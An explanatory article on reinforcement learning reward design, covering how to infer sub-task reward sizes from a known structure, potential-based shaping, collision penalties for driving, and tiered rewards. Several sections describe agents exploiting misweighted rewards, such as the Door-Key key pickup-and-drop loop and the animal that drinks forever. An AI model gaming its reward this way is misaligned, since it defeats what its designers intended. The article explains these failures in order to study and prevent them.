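# Inferring the sizes of sub-task rewards when the structure of a reward function is given

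## Reward functions whose structure is known and whose numbers are not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Its designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives numerical scores to what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total score as high as possible. Designers can often list the events and sub-tasks that the function should reward or penalise, but deciding how large each reward should be is harder. Researchers have therefore built methods in which the designer specifies the reward function's structure and leaves some or all of its numbers blank, and an algorithm infers the missing values from evidence about what the designer wants.

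The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe as a loop. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and selects an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards along the trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted:

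G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so a reward's contribution to the return depends on when it arrives as well as on its size. A reward of 1 that arrives on the twentieth step adds about 0.83 to the return if γ is 0.99, and about 0.14 if γ is 0.9.

### Three ways to write a structure

A reward structure is the designer's choice of which events, features or conditions earn reward and how they combine, without the numbers. The oldest and simplest format is a weighted sum. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write the reward of a trajectory ξ as

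r(ξ; w) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

where each φ is a feature, some measurable fact about the trajectory, and each w is a weight, the number that sets how much that feature counts. For a car journey, the features that Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest include the duration in seconds and the cost in dollars. Suppose one route takes 1,200 seconds and costs $4 in tolls, and another takes 1,500 seconds and is free. With weights of −1 per second and −50 per dollar, the toll road scores −1,400 and the free road −1,500, so the agent pays the toll. Change the second weight to −100 and the toll road drops to −1,600. The structure is the same in both cases and the behaviour is the opposite.

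Weighted sums can express complicated rewards, because the designer can make the features as complicated as they like. But they are awkward when the reward depends on the order of events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent in a grid world that has to visit a coffee machine and then an office. Arriving at the office should earn a reward of 1 if the agent has already been to the coffee machine and 0 if it has not, but you can't tell from the agent's position on the grid whether it has.

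A reward machine handles this with a finite-state automaton, which has a few internal states and rules for moving between them. After each step of the agent, a labelling function identifies which events of interest have just occurred. These events determine whether the machine moves to another state or stays in the same one, and each such transition gives a reward. In the coffee task, the reward machine moves from its initial state to a second state when the agent reaches the coffee machine. It then moves to an accepting state, which marks success, when the agent reaches the office, and this transition gives a reward of 1. A separate rejecting state marks failure that the agent cannot undo. Since the internal state records how far the task has progressed, the grid position and the machine state together determine the reward, and standard learning algorithms apply again. The numbers in a reward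 machine are the rewards on its transitions. Here all but one are 0, but a designer who wants to reward the agent for reaching the coffee machine has to choose an amount.

The third format is an ordinary program with blanks in it. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, take the idea from program synthesis, where a programmer writes a partial program, called a sketch, and a computer fills in the missing details. Each blank is called a hole and written ?₁, ?₂ and so on. In their work the holes are numbers, and most of them are the sizes of sub-task rewards. A sub-task reward is the reward or penalty for completing one step, or causing one event, within a larger task.

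### The Door-Key task

Their first example, Door-Key, belongs to MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that researchers use to test how well agents explore. In an 8 × 8 grid, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a yellow door in a grey wall and reach a green goal tile on the other side. It sees at most a 7 × 7 area in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. MiniGrid's default actions are turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens and closes doors) and done. The agent receives no reward until it reaches the goal. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) gives the standard formula for the goal reward as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With 100 steps allowed, an agent that arrives after 20 steps receives 0.82 and one that arrives after 90 receives 0.19.

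Zhou and Li's sketch replaces this with a function that responds to five events. At every step, the function determines from the latest state and action which event, if any, has occurred, and returns the corresponding reward.

| Hole | Event | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| ?₁ | Reach the goal | ?₁ |
| ?₂ | Unlock the door | ?₂ |
| ?₃ | Close the door | ?₃, until the accumulated penalty would exceed ?₂; then 0 |
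| ?₄ | Pick up the key | ?₄ before the agent has unlocked the door; then 0 |
| ?₅ | Drop the key | ?₅ before the agent has unlocked the door; then 0 |

Three of the five lines depend on earlier steps in the trajectory, which a plain list of rewards could not express. The line for closing the door also has holes in its condition. Suppose ?₂ is 0.5 and ?₃ is −0.2. The agent loses 0.2 for each of the first two closings. A third penalty would bring the total to 0.6, more than the 0.5 reward for unlocking, so the agent loses nothing for the third closing. If the designer raises ?₂ to 0.7, the agent loses 0.2 for the third closing as well. Zhou and Li point out that their reward function is not linear in its holes, because changing the reward for unlocking can change the penalty for closing.

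The three formats overlap a good deal. A program whose holes only multiply event counts would be a weighted sum, and Zhou and Li show how to turn an automaton into a sketch by adding a variable that holds the automaton's current state. Whichever format the designer picks, the values are still unknown.

### Why the numbers are harder

Zhou and Li assume, without testing it, that people can supply the high-level structure of a reward function but struggle with the amounts. This needs some qualification, because choosing the terms is not trivial either. Two of the three steps in Shi and Knox's framework deal with finding suitable terms and removing redundant ones. But a designer can check much of a structure by reading it. Anyone who understands Door-Key can see that the key matters, that the door has to be unlocked before the goal is reachable, and that dropping an unused key is a step backwards,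 but they can't see in the same way that the key is worth 0.2.

Weights are hard to choose partly because a reward has no natural unit, while its features often have different ones, such as seconds, dollars and metres per second squared. The weights set the exchange rates between these units. In the example of the two roads, the agent switches to the free road when a dollar counts for more than 75 seconds, and a designer may well have an opinion about that rate. Few people have an opinion about a weight of −75 on dollars alone, and it becomes −1.25 if someone records the duration in minutes and keeps the weight on time at −1.

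Only the relative sizes of the rewards affect which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c multiplies the return of every trajectory by c, so the expected returns of all policies keep their order. Shi and Knox express this geometrically, saying that only the direction of the weight vector matters, so n weights contain n − 1 free quantities. The Door-Key sketch has the same property, because its one condition compares ?₂ with a multiple of ?₃, and scaling both by c doesn't change the result. If the goal reward is positive, the designer can therefore fix ?₁ at 1 and find four numbers instead of five.

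This invariance does not extend to adding a constant, as two exercises in Sutton and Barto's chapter show. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and does not change which policy is best. In a task that ends on success, adding a constant can change the best policy, so the zero point of the rewards matters even though their scale is arbitrary. For example, if the Door-Key agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and an extra 0.1 on every step, without discounting, then reaching the goal in 20 steps earns 3, while wandering for 100 steps without reaching it earns 10.

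Scale also matters when a method models behaviour as approximately optimal. Zhou and Li use a model in which the probability of a trajectory grows with the exponential of its total reward, as do Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In such a model, other things being equal, a trajectory with a return of 2 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a return of 1. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the ratio becomes about 22,000. The best trajectory stays the same, but the model now describes an agent that chooses it far more consistently.

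A designer also has to wait until training is over to see how a reward function affects behaviour. In the meantime, people fall back on judging each number by itself. In a controlled study, Booth et al. (2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*) found that experts typically weigh the relative goodness of each state-action pair, although the algorithm will maximise the cumulative sum. The resulting functions often specified the wrong task. A penalty of 0.01 per step looks negligible next to a goal reward of 1, but over 100 steps it cancels the goal reward.

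### Two jobs for one number

Some of the difficulty is that the purpose of a sub-task reward can be ambiguous. A designer may use it to specify what they want, or to guide an agent that has not yet learned how to achieve it. Sutton and Barto hold that rewards should only specify what the designer wants. In their example, a chess program should earn reward for winning but not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because an agent rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even at the cost of the game. They think knowledge about how to win belongs elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy.

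A function that gives a reward only at the goal describes the task correctly, but in practice it gives the learning algorithm almost no reward to learn from. An untrained agent in Door-Key acts more or less at random, and it has to find the key, take it to the door, unlock the door and cross the far room before it receives any reward.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) describe an experiment that separates the two jobs. Their simulated animal lives in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, which the experimenters use to judge it, rises by one for every time step it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness directly, but the animal cannot eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 on each step. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the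 four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each function, they let agents learn over lifetimes of 75,000 steps and recorded their average fitness.

Many of these functions produced fitter animals than the best function that ignored thirst, and every one that did so included a penalty for being thirsty while hungry. The best penalty was 0.04 (a reward of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, compared with −0.01 for being only hungry), and only penalties in a narrow range around that value helped. Other functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the animal kept drinking but did not eat often enough.

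A reward function that stated only what the experimenters wanted would set the penalty for thirst to zero, but the penalty that best guided learning was 0.04. That value is specific to one learning algorithm and one length of life. Given unlimited time, the algorithm would in principle find the best policy for any reward function, so the penalty partly made up for a lack of time.

A second experiment in the same paper illustrates this with boxes that contain food. In one version, the food appeared only halfway through the animal's life, after 10,000 steps. The best reward function penalized a hungry animal less for a half-open box (−0.01) than for a closed one (−0.05). Animals with this function practised opening boxes throughout the first half of their lives, although this did not increase their fitness at the time, and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared.

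The reward for picking up the key in Door-Key is of the same kind. No designer wants the key moved for its own sake, but a positive ?₄ may get the agent to the door.

### Proxy reward, true reward and the reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto turned this separation into a formal problem. It consists of an agent, a set of reward functions the agent could receive, a distribution of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness function. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the framework. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe a designer who evaluates behaviour with an objective reward function and is free to choose which reward function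 to build into the agent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who credit this line of work, call it the reward design problem. They define it by a true reward function, a model of the world without rewards, a set of proxy reward functions from which the designer can choose, and a model of how the agent will behave under each proxy. The true reward function is the one that would express what the designer wants, and the proxy is the one the designer writes down. The designer's task is to pick the proxy under which the agent's behaviour scores well by the true reward.

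Singh and his co-authors expect the proxy reward to differ from the true reward because agents are limited, so a good designer departs from the true reward on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the two to differ because designers are limited and make mistakes. Anyone inferring the missing numbers therefore has to decide whether to look for the true weights or the weights that train an agent fastest. An agent may learn slowly or not at all from the true weights, even if a method recovers them perfectly. The weights that train an agent fastest may include a thirst penalty of 0.04, which would be a poor guide to what anyone values.

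Evidence for either kind of number can come from several sources. An expert can demonstrate the task, and an algorithm can look for values that explain the demonstrations. A person can compare pairs of behaviours and say which is better. The designer's first draft of the numbers is also informative when read in light of the situations the designer had in mind, which is the idea behind inverse reward design. One can also train agents on candidate values and score what they do. Before gathering any of this evidence, the designer can usually state some symbolic constraints on the holes, such as that the goal reward is the largest.

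## How wrong numbers change what an agent learns

A badly chosen number can do damage in two ways, both of which can happen in Door-Key. It can make some unwanted behaviour the best policy, so that the more the agent learns, the worse it gets from the designer's point of view. It can also leave the best policy unchanged but keep the agent from finding it.

### The key loop

Zhou and Li warn that if dropping the key costs less than picking it up earns, the agent will do both over and over instead of going to the goal. Suppose picking up the key earns 0.5, dropping it costs 0.1, reaching the goal earns 1, the other two holes are 0 and the discount rate is 0.99. An agent facing the key picks it up and receives 0.5. One step later it drops the key, which costs 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, so the round brings in 0.401. The next round starts two steps later and is worth 0.99² = 0.9801 times as much, and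 so on. Looping forever is therefore worth

0.401 × (1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + …) = 0.401 ÷ (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 20

An agent that picks up the key and reaches the goal on the twentieth step collects 0.5 + 0.83 = 1.33. Four rounds of the loop earn more than that in eight steps. A time limit doesn't help much, since the loop earns about 12.8 in 100 steps. The goal reward is the largest number in this function, but it would have to be about 24 to beat the endless loop, and more in a larger grid.

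The obvious repair is to make dropping the key cost as much as picking it up earns. With a penalty of 0.5, though, the loop still earns about 0.25. The penalty comes one step after the reward and so counts for slightly less, which leaves 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005 per round. The gain disappears when

?₄ + γ?₅ ≤ 0

which here means a penalty of at least 0.505. Whether a smaller penalty does any harm depends on what else the agent could be doing.

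| Penalty for dropping the key | Value of looping forever | Equally good alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.478 | about 1.33 | Fetch the key and reach the goal on step 20 |
| 0.495 | 0.50 | Pick up the key and keep it |
| 0.505 | 0.00 | Do nothing |

So the leftover 0.25 is no reason to loop, because an agent that picks up the key once and keeps it earns 0.5. If the agent already holds the key, another round starts with the penalty of 0.5, and picking the key up again a step later is worth only 0.495 after discounting. Zhou and Li's constraint that the two rewards add up to zero or less ignores discounting but still rules out the harmful loop.

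The table also shows that behaviour can change abruptly. Raising the penalty from 0.47 to 0.48 changes the best policy from looping forever to going to the goal. Raising it further, to 0.6 or 5, doesn't change the best policy, because an agent following it never drops the key.

### Rewards that cancel

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a general way of adding rewards without creating such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising that state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

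F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and this form of it is potential-based shaping. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) summarises the theorem as showing that adding F changes neither the optimal policy nor the order of any two policies by return. This holds for every choice of Φ. No other kind of shaping reward can give the same guarantee without assumptions about the environment's rewards and dynamics.

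In the key loop, let the potential be 0 when the agent doesn't have the key and 0.505 when it does. Picking up the key then gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.505 = 0.5. Dropping it gives 0.99 × 0 − 0.505 = −0.505, which one step's discount reduces to −0.5, so the round adds up to zero. The formula sets the drop penalty exactly at the break-even point, so the designer doesn't have to work it out.

The same thing happens on every path. Each potential enters the sum once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in a state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Over a trajectory of T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

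total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

Terminal states must have zero potential so that the total shaping reward is −Φ(first state), which the agent cannot influence. Müller and Kudenko point out that this also applies to the state in which a time limit cuts off an episode. Otherwise, an agent could gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

In Door-Key, the formula makes an agent lose 0.505 − 0.5 = 0.005 on every step that it merely holds the key, and over time these penalties cancel the 0.5 it received for picking the key up. Zhou and Li's sketch assigns rewards only to events, so it has no such per-step penalty. Even with a pick-up reward of 0.5 and a drop penalty of 0.505, it is therefore not potential-based, and the agent keeps the 0.5. This hardly matters when every solution requires the key. But if the door were already open, the agent would have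 a reason to make a detour for a key it didn't need.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem is about which policies are best, but people usually add shaping rewards to find a good policy sooner. Müller and Kudenko show that shaping can do badly at this even with the best possible potential. Their agent had to cross a 25 × 25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. They set the potential of each square to its true value, which is the return an optimal agent would get from there. Every optimal move then has a shaped reward of zero and every other move has a negative one, so the reward from a single step is enough to tell whether a move is optimal.

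The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps updating an estimate, the Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent learned quickly but took a while to settle. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 training steps. If the estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. If they start too low, the first mediocre action it tries can look like an improvement, so the agent keeps repeating it.

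Wiewiora had already proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values include the potential. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the agent a first guess at the Q-values. This is close to Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about how to succeed somewhere other than the reward function. The first guess doesn't change which policy is optimal, but the agent can take a long time to unlearn a poor guess.

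The size of the potential matters too. Suppose it rises from 0.5 to 0.504 as the agent makes a little progress. With a discount rate of 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.5 ≈ −0.001, so the agent receives a small penalty for moving in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko prove that a continuous potential function always gives some small steps a shaping reward with the wrong sign.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a more realistic problem, training a simulated humanoid robot to run. They added three terms to guide the robot to keep its torso upright, its body at a certain height and its leg joints in regular positions. In one version, the robot received the value of each term on every step. In the other, it received only the change in that value, as in the formula for F. The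 potential-based version learned only slightly faster. Its main advantage here was being far less sensitive to the weights, which the researchers varied from a tenth to ten times their tuned values.

When the direct terms had large weights, the robot ran worse in order to satisfy them. The reward for an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Jeon and colleagues left out the discount rate when calculating the shaping rewards because training was unstable with it. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not strictly apply, so the tolerance for wrong weights is an experimental result.

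### Penalties too large to learn from

A penalty can cause the opposite problem to the key loop by making an agent avoid a place it needs to go. Zhou and Li's example is the penalty for closing the door. An untrained agent might wander up to the door with the key and unlock it, earning 0.5. It then acts mostly at random, closing the door three times on average and reaching the goal on one visit in ten. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of 0.1 per closing makes such a visit worth 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the agent has a reason to come back. With a penalty of 1, the visit is worth 0.5 − 3 + 0.1 = −2.4, and the agent does better by staying away from the door.

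A fully trained agent walks through the door without closing it, so it never incurs either penalty, and the best policy is the same in both cases. But the agent can only learn to do this by practising at the door, which is why Zhou and Li's sketch caps the penalty.

Collision penalties in autonomous driving raise the same problem with more at stake. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) discuss the objection that a severe penalty could leave a learning car permanently parked. Early in training, the car is too dangerous to drive, and if the algorithm learns this, the car stops moving and never improves.

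The published reward functions they examined erred in the other direction. They reviewed 19 publications and studied 10 in detail. For nine of these, they could compare the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

Getting this order right is not enough, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a car earns 100 for completing a trip, 50 minus a penalty for crashing halfway, and 0 for staying parked. If the penalty is 10, a crash earns 40, which is more than staying parked. If the penalty is 60, a crash earns −10, so the two are in the right order. But with a penalty of 60, driving still has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as fewer than ten trips in eleven end in a crash. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a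 crash, the penalty has to be about 1,000,000 for staying parked to have the higher expected return.

Knox and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the nine reward functions, one of which was for a racing video game. For each, they found the crash rate at which driving and parking would be equally good, then compared it with rough estimates of human drivers' crash rates. Even under the strictest reward function, driving would be better than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

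A collision penalty of 1,000,000 may accurately reflect what people want and still be useless for training an agent that has just started learning. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the collision weight in the true reward function to reflect an acceptable real-world risk, but starting training with a much smaller weight and raising it to the true value as the car's driving improves.

### Tuning by trial and error

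People mostly adjust the numbers until the agent behaves well. Eight author groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions for driving, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. Booth et al. surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

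Designing a reward by trial and error does catch some mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loops in the driving rewards, and they think this may be because anyone who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. A reward that is too tolerant of rare crashes is presumably much harder to notice in a few training runs. The designer also risks tuning the reward to the quirks of one learning algorithm and then using it with another.

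Booth and her co-authors tested this with a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's hungry and thirsty animal. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and the score was again the number of steps without hunger. A reward function still had four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and each number could take nine values between −1 and 1. The researchers discarded functions that obviously encoded the wrong task, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each function, ranked the functions by score, and repeated the process with different discount rates and learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.

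Changing the discount rate or the learning rate produced almost unrelated rankings of the reward functions. Booth et al. measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.07 when the discount rate changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. One function gave a reward of 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs with each discount rate, its average score was about 13,000 with a rate of 0.99 and about 94,000 with a rate of 0.8.

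Switching to a different algorithm had similar effects. A test with 107 reward functions written by human experts compared four algorithms, Q-learning and three that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The correlation between the functions' scores under two algorithms was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C. One function's average score was about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, which means the A2C agents essentially never learned the task.

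The low correlations may make the problem look more general than it is. Kendall's tau measures only how similarly the functions are ordered, not how far apart their scores are. If hundreds of functions work about equally well, chance will largely decide their order, and two rankings will differ even though a designer could safely use any of the functions. Functions that succeed in one setting and fail in another are stronger evidence of the problem.

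The 107 functions came from a study in which 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning had an hour to train the best agent they could. They chose the algorithm, its settings and the reward function, and tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task reward, but 97% of the participants added guidance. The submitted functions had the right optimal policy in 83% of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

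One participant set the reward at 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and negative values for the two thirsty states. Each number looks sensible on its own, but together they make drinking forever the best policy, because an agent that stays at the water can collect 0.3 on most steps. As in the key loop, the agent can keep collecting a small positive reward.

Booth et al. also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had rejected a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a function that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000. The 68% figure depends on a fairly generous definition of overfitting, since a lead of 20,000 with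 any one algorithm was enough and the highest conceivable score was 1,000,000.

### When the exact value matters

A set of experiments from 2025 gives a more relaxed picture. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained 517 policies for a simulated human arm that the agent moves by activating its muscles. In the task they varied most, a display shows a colour and the agent has to press the matching one of four buttons. The reward on each step has three terms:

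reward = w₁ × bonus − w₂ × distance − w₃ × effort

The bonus is 1 when the agent presses the correct button and 0 otherwise. The distance term measures how far the fingertip is from the button, and the effort term penalises strenuous or jerky movement. Selder and colleagues changed one weight at a time.

Without the effort term, the agent reached a 100% success rate with every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100. Varying the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference. A large bonus slowed learning, with training taking about 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at a weight of 100. With a bonus weight below 0.5, the agent moved its finger to the button but usually didn't press it. Leaving out either the bonus or the distance term reduced the success rate to under 25%, so including both terms mattered more than weighting them precisely.

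The weights mattered more in two cases, one of which was the effort penalty. The researchers tried four ways of measuring effort, and with three of them, weights above 10 left the agent unable to do the task, apart from sometimes pressing the nearest button. Some of these agents didn't move at all. Like the agent that avoids the door, they could escape the penalty by not attempting the task.

The other case was a tracking task, in which the agent had to keep its fingertip inside a moving sphere and received the bonus on every step it did so. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made the tracking worse. Selder and colleagues suspect this is because the bonus accumulates over the trial. In the button task, a correct press ends the trial, so the agent can earn the bonus only once per trial.

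These results are compatible with those of Booth et al. Selder and colleagues varied the weights and kept the learning method largely the same, whereas Booth et al. tested whether the same rewards would still work with a different learner. A weight can work over a wide range with one algorithm and a different range with another. The two tasks also differ. In the hunger task, as in the key loop, rewards can repeat: the animal can remain in some of the four conditions for many steps and receive the same reward on each, so even a small error adds up.

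The exact size of a one-off bonus for finishing the task therefore matters fairly little, as long as it is large enough to make finishing worthwhile. Rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly need more care, but often they only have to be on the right side of a threshold. In Door-Key, a drop penalty of 0.6 works as well as one of 0.505, and the designer can write the condition as an inequality before training. Penalties for mistakes that an agent can't avoid early in training also have an upper limit, which depends on how often the agent still makes those mistakes and is harder to know in advance.

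Precision matters most when the final policy has to keep trading one reward term off against another. In the driving example, each collision penalty implies a particular crash rate above which the car should stay parked, so there is no wide range of equally good values. Doubling the penalty from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000 roughly halves that crash rate. Designers can use training runs to see how the car behaves under each penalty, but they need evidence about what people want to decide how much risk is acceptable.

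## Stating orderings and limits that fix or bound the numbers

Before gathering any evidence about what people want, a designer can reduce the number of reward terms and rule out ranges of values for those that remain. For some kinds of task, the numbers follow from an ordering the designer already has in mind.

### From objectives to terms

Every term in a weighted sum needs a weight, so it helps to start with few terms. Shi and Knox begin by listing everything the designer wants and asking why each item matters. In their driving example, the designer wants to avoid traffic and construction to save time, and tolls to save money. The designer keeps asking why until the answers stop getting more basic, then looks for something measurable to represent each objective. For example, peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) can represent collisions, and a satisfaction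 score can represent the passenger's comfort. If an agent could easily game one of these measures, Shi and Knox recommend using several.

The next step removes terms that duplicate each other. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it affects, and scores each variable by how undesirable it is to include, for example because it is hard to measure. A variable counts as covered if the reward function includes it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The goal is to find the set of terms with the lowest total score that covers everything the designer cares about.

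Suppose that trip duration and jerk are the only causes of passenger satisfaction. Asking passengers costs 10, and measuring duration, jerk or the trip's price costs 1 each. Including all four variables costs 13. Including only duration, jerk and price costs 3, still accounts for satisfaction, and leaves the designer one fewer weight to find. The best choice is harder to see in larger graphs, but Shi and Knox prove that finding it is equivalent to finding the lowest-cost way to cut a network in two, which standard algorithms do quickly.

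Errors in the graph carry over to the reward function. If satisfaction also depends on the temperature in the car and the designer forgot to draw that arrow, the reward function no longer accounts for temperature. The arrows also don't show the shape of each effect. For example, passengers may not notice jerk below a certain level, in which case no single weight on jerk can reproduce their satisfaction. The two steps are also somewhat in tension, since one moves from means to ends and the other may replace an end with its causes. Shi and Knox give proofs and examples but report no trials with actual designers. They find the weights afterwards by asking someone to compare trajectories.

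### Constraints on the holes

With the terms chosen, the designer can write down conditions that the numbers have to satisfy. In Zhou and Li's framework, a symbolic constraint is a statement about the holes that is either true or false of any given set of values. The simplest kind fixes the sign of one hole. A relational constraint compares holes with each other. For Door-Key, Zhou and Li use five conditions, shown here with one correction:

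| Intended property | Constraint | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing earns more than reaching the goal | ?₂, ?₃, ?₄, ?₅ ≤ ?₁ | Relational |
| Apart from the goal, nothing earns more than unlocking the door | ?₃, ?₄, ?₅ ≤ ?₂ | Relational |
| Picking up and dropping an unused key brings no gain | ?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0 | Relational |
| Closing the door never earns a reward | ?₃ ≤ 0 | Sign |
| The penalty for closing the door is mild | ?₂ + ?₃ ≥ 0 | Relational |

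The last row corrects a constraint that Zhou and Li's appendix prints as ?₃ + ?₂ ≤ 0. They describe it as a limit on the penalty, but the printed version sets a minimum. If unlocking the door earns 0.5, it allows a penalty of 0.5 or 5 for closing the door and forbids a penalty of 0.2. It would also give the penalty almost no effect, because the sketch caps the total penalty at the reward for unlocking. A penalty of 0.7 would exceed that cap at the first closing, so the agent would never be penalized. Reversing the inequality gives the limit they describe, so the printed sign is almost certainly a mistake.

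Correct signs alone still allow many bad rewards. For example, every sign is right in the key loop, which gives 0.5 for picking up the key and −0.1 for dropping it. If the goal reward is fixed at 1 and the other four holes have the right signs and sizes drawn at random between 0 and 1, only about 21% of the draws satisfy all the relational constraints.

The constraints still leave infinitely many valid sets of numbers, and some are more useful than others. Zhou and Li trained agents with three randomly chosen valid sets in each of three tasks. In a 16 × 16 version of Door-Key, agents learned faster with all three sets than with MiniGrid's default reward. In KeyCorridor, where the agent searches several rooms for a key and then picks up a ball behind a locked door, agents learned more slowly with all three sets than with the default. The constraints rule out mistakes the designer has thought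 of, but they don't ensure that agents will learn well from the reward function.

### How far apart the rewards must be

Rewards can be ordered correctly and still produce bad behaviour if the gaps between them are wrong. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Tiered Reward* (a separate project from Zhou and Li's), using a small textbook grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. They drew 1,000 random reward functions that ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava. For 90.5% of them, the policy that earned the most reward was plainly worse than some other policy.

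A policy is "plainly inferior" if another policy dominates it. One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly better on at least one of the two. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal.

One of their examples gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for each step on an ordinary square and 0 for the goal, with a discount rate of 0.9. Lava ends the episode, so the agent pays for it only once, whereas wandering forever costs 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. An agent one step from the lava and three steps from the goal gets −1.8 by going into the lava and about −2.4 by going to the goal. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by requiring

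r(obstacle) < r ÷ (1 − γ) < r(goal)

The middle term is the return from staying on ordinary squares forever. Reaching the goal must be better than that, and hitting an obstacle must be worse. Each step of delay then lowers the return of a trajectory that ends at the goal and raises the return of one that ends at an obstacle. A policy that dominated the optimal one would therefore have a higher return, which is a contradiction. So the optimal policy is Pareto-optimal whatever the environment's transition probabilities are.

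This guarantee does not settle the hardest trade-offs. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in 90% of runs and hits an obstacle in the other 10%, while a more cautious policy reaches the goal in 80%, hits an obstacle in 2%, and does neither in the rest. Neither policy dominates the other. If ordinary squares give 0, the goal gives 1 and all arrivals happen at the same time, the bolder policy has the higher return when the penalty for hitting an obstacle is below 1.25, and the cautious policy does when it is above 1.25. Any positive penalty satisfies the inequality, so the designer still has to choose its size.

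Tasks with intermediate steps can have more tiers. The best tier then gets a reward of at most 0, and each lower tier must be worse than the next one up by a factor of more than 1 ÷ (1 − γ). Door-Key could have four: no key, key in hand, door unlocked and goal reached. Zhou and colleagues' recipe sets the goal at 0, then repeatedly divides by 1 − γ and subtracts a small constant. With a constant of 0.1, this gives

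| Discount rate | No key | Key in hand | Door unlocked | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −11.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −1,010.1 | −10.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

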